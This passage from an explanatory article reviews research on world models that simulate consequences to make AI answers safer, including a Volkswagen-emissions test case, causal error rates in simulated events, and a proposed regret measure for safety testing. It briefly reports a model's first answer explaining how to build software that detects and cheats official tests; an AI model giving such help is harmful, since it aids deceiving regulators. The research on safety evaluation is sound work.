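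Only one test compared the forecasts with a real outcome. The prompt described the plan behind the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected official tests and reduced a car's emissions during them, but left out names and dates. The first answer explained how to build such software. The simulator then predicted investigations and a public outcry, and the revised answer advised against the idea. The scandal is so well known that the model may have recognised it anyway, and one success doesn't show how often the forecasts are right.

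Of the errors Sun and colleagues found in the simulated events, 71.6% were causal, meaning that one event didn't plausibly lead to the next. This figure is a share of the errors, not the simulator's overall error rate, but it suggests that the simulator is weakest at predicting what causes what, which the method depends on most. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that simulating consequences leads a model to give answers that another model rates as safer.

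### What current safety tests leave out

The review by Wang and colleagues of 163 works on the safety of world models finds similar gaps across the field. Long-term comparisons of alternative actions are especially rare, because most datasets record only what actually happened. Running the alternatives in a simulator helps only if the simulator doesn't share the world model's mistakes, and trying them on a real robot may be dangerous.

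Wang and colleagues propose giving the same candidates to the world model and to an independent, accurate simulator. The main measure would be how much worse the world model's choice is than the best safe candidate:

$$\text{regret}=U_{\text{ref}}(\tau^*)-U_{\text{ref}}(\hat\tau)$$

$U_{\text{ref}}$ is the value according to the independent simulator, $\tau^*$ is the best safe candidate by that value, and $\hat\tau$ is the world model's choice. Testers would also count how often the model classified an unsafe plan as safe. Madapathi's experiment comes close to this design because it compares the candidates' true outcomes, but it covers only three steps. A perfect ranking doesn't help if no candidate is safe, so Wang and colleagues also recommend measuring how often the planner proposes a known safe option.

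Rare disasters are also hard to measure, because random tests contain too few of them and tests that deliberately include many don't show how often they would occur in normal use. A single total of harms can also be misleading, since it can fall after a change that prevents many minor collisions but makes a fatal one more likely, even though that change doesn't improve safety. Sensors and human judges may miss delayed damage, and a language model acting as judge may make the same mistakes as the system it assesses.

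Most studies also examine only one part of the process. Some measure predictions without checking whether they changed the plan, while others count collisions without recording what the world model predicted. Few retest a system after a series of updates, although a single update can change the predictions, the ranking of plans and the reliability of the backup. None of the tests that Wang and colleagues compared measures all five of the following under one definition of a hazard: the accuracy of the model's internal state, its ranking of alternatives, the physical harm, the speed of intervention and the ability to undo a faulty update.
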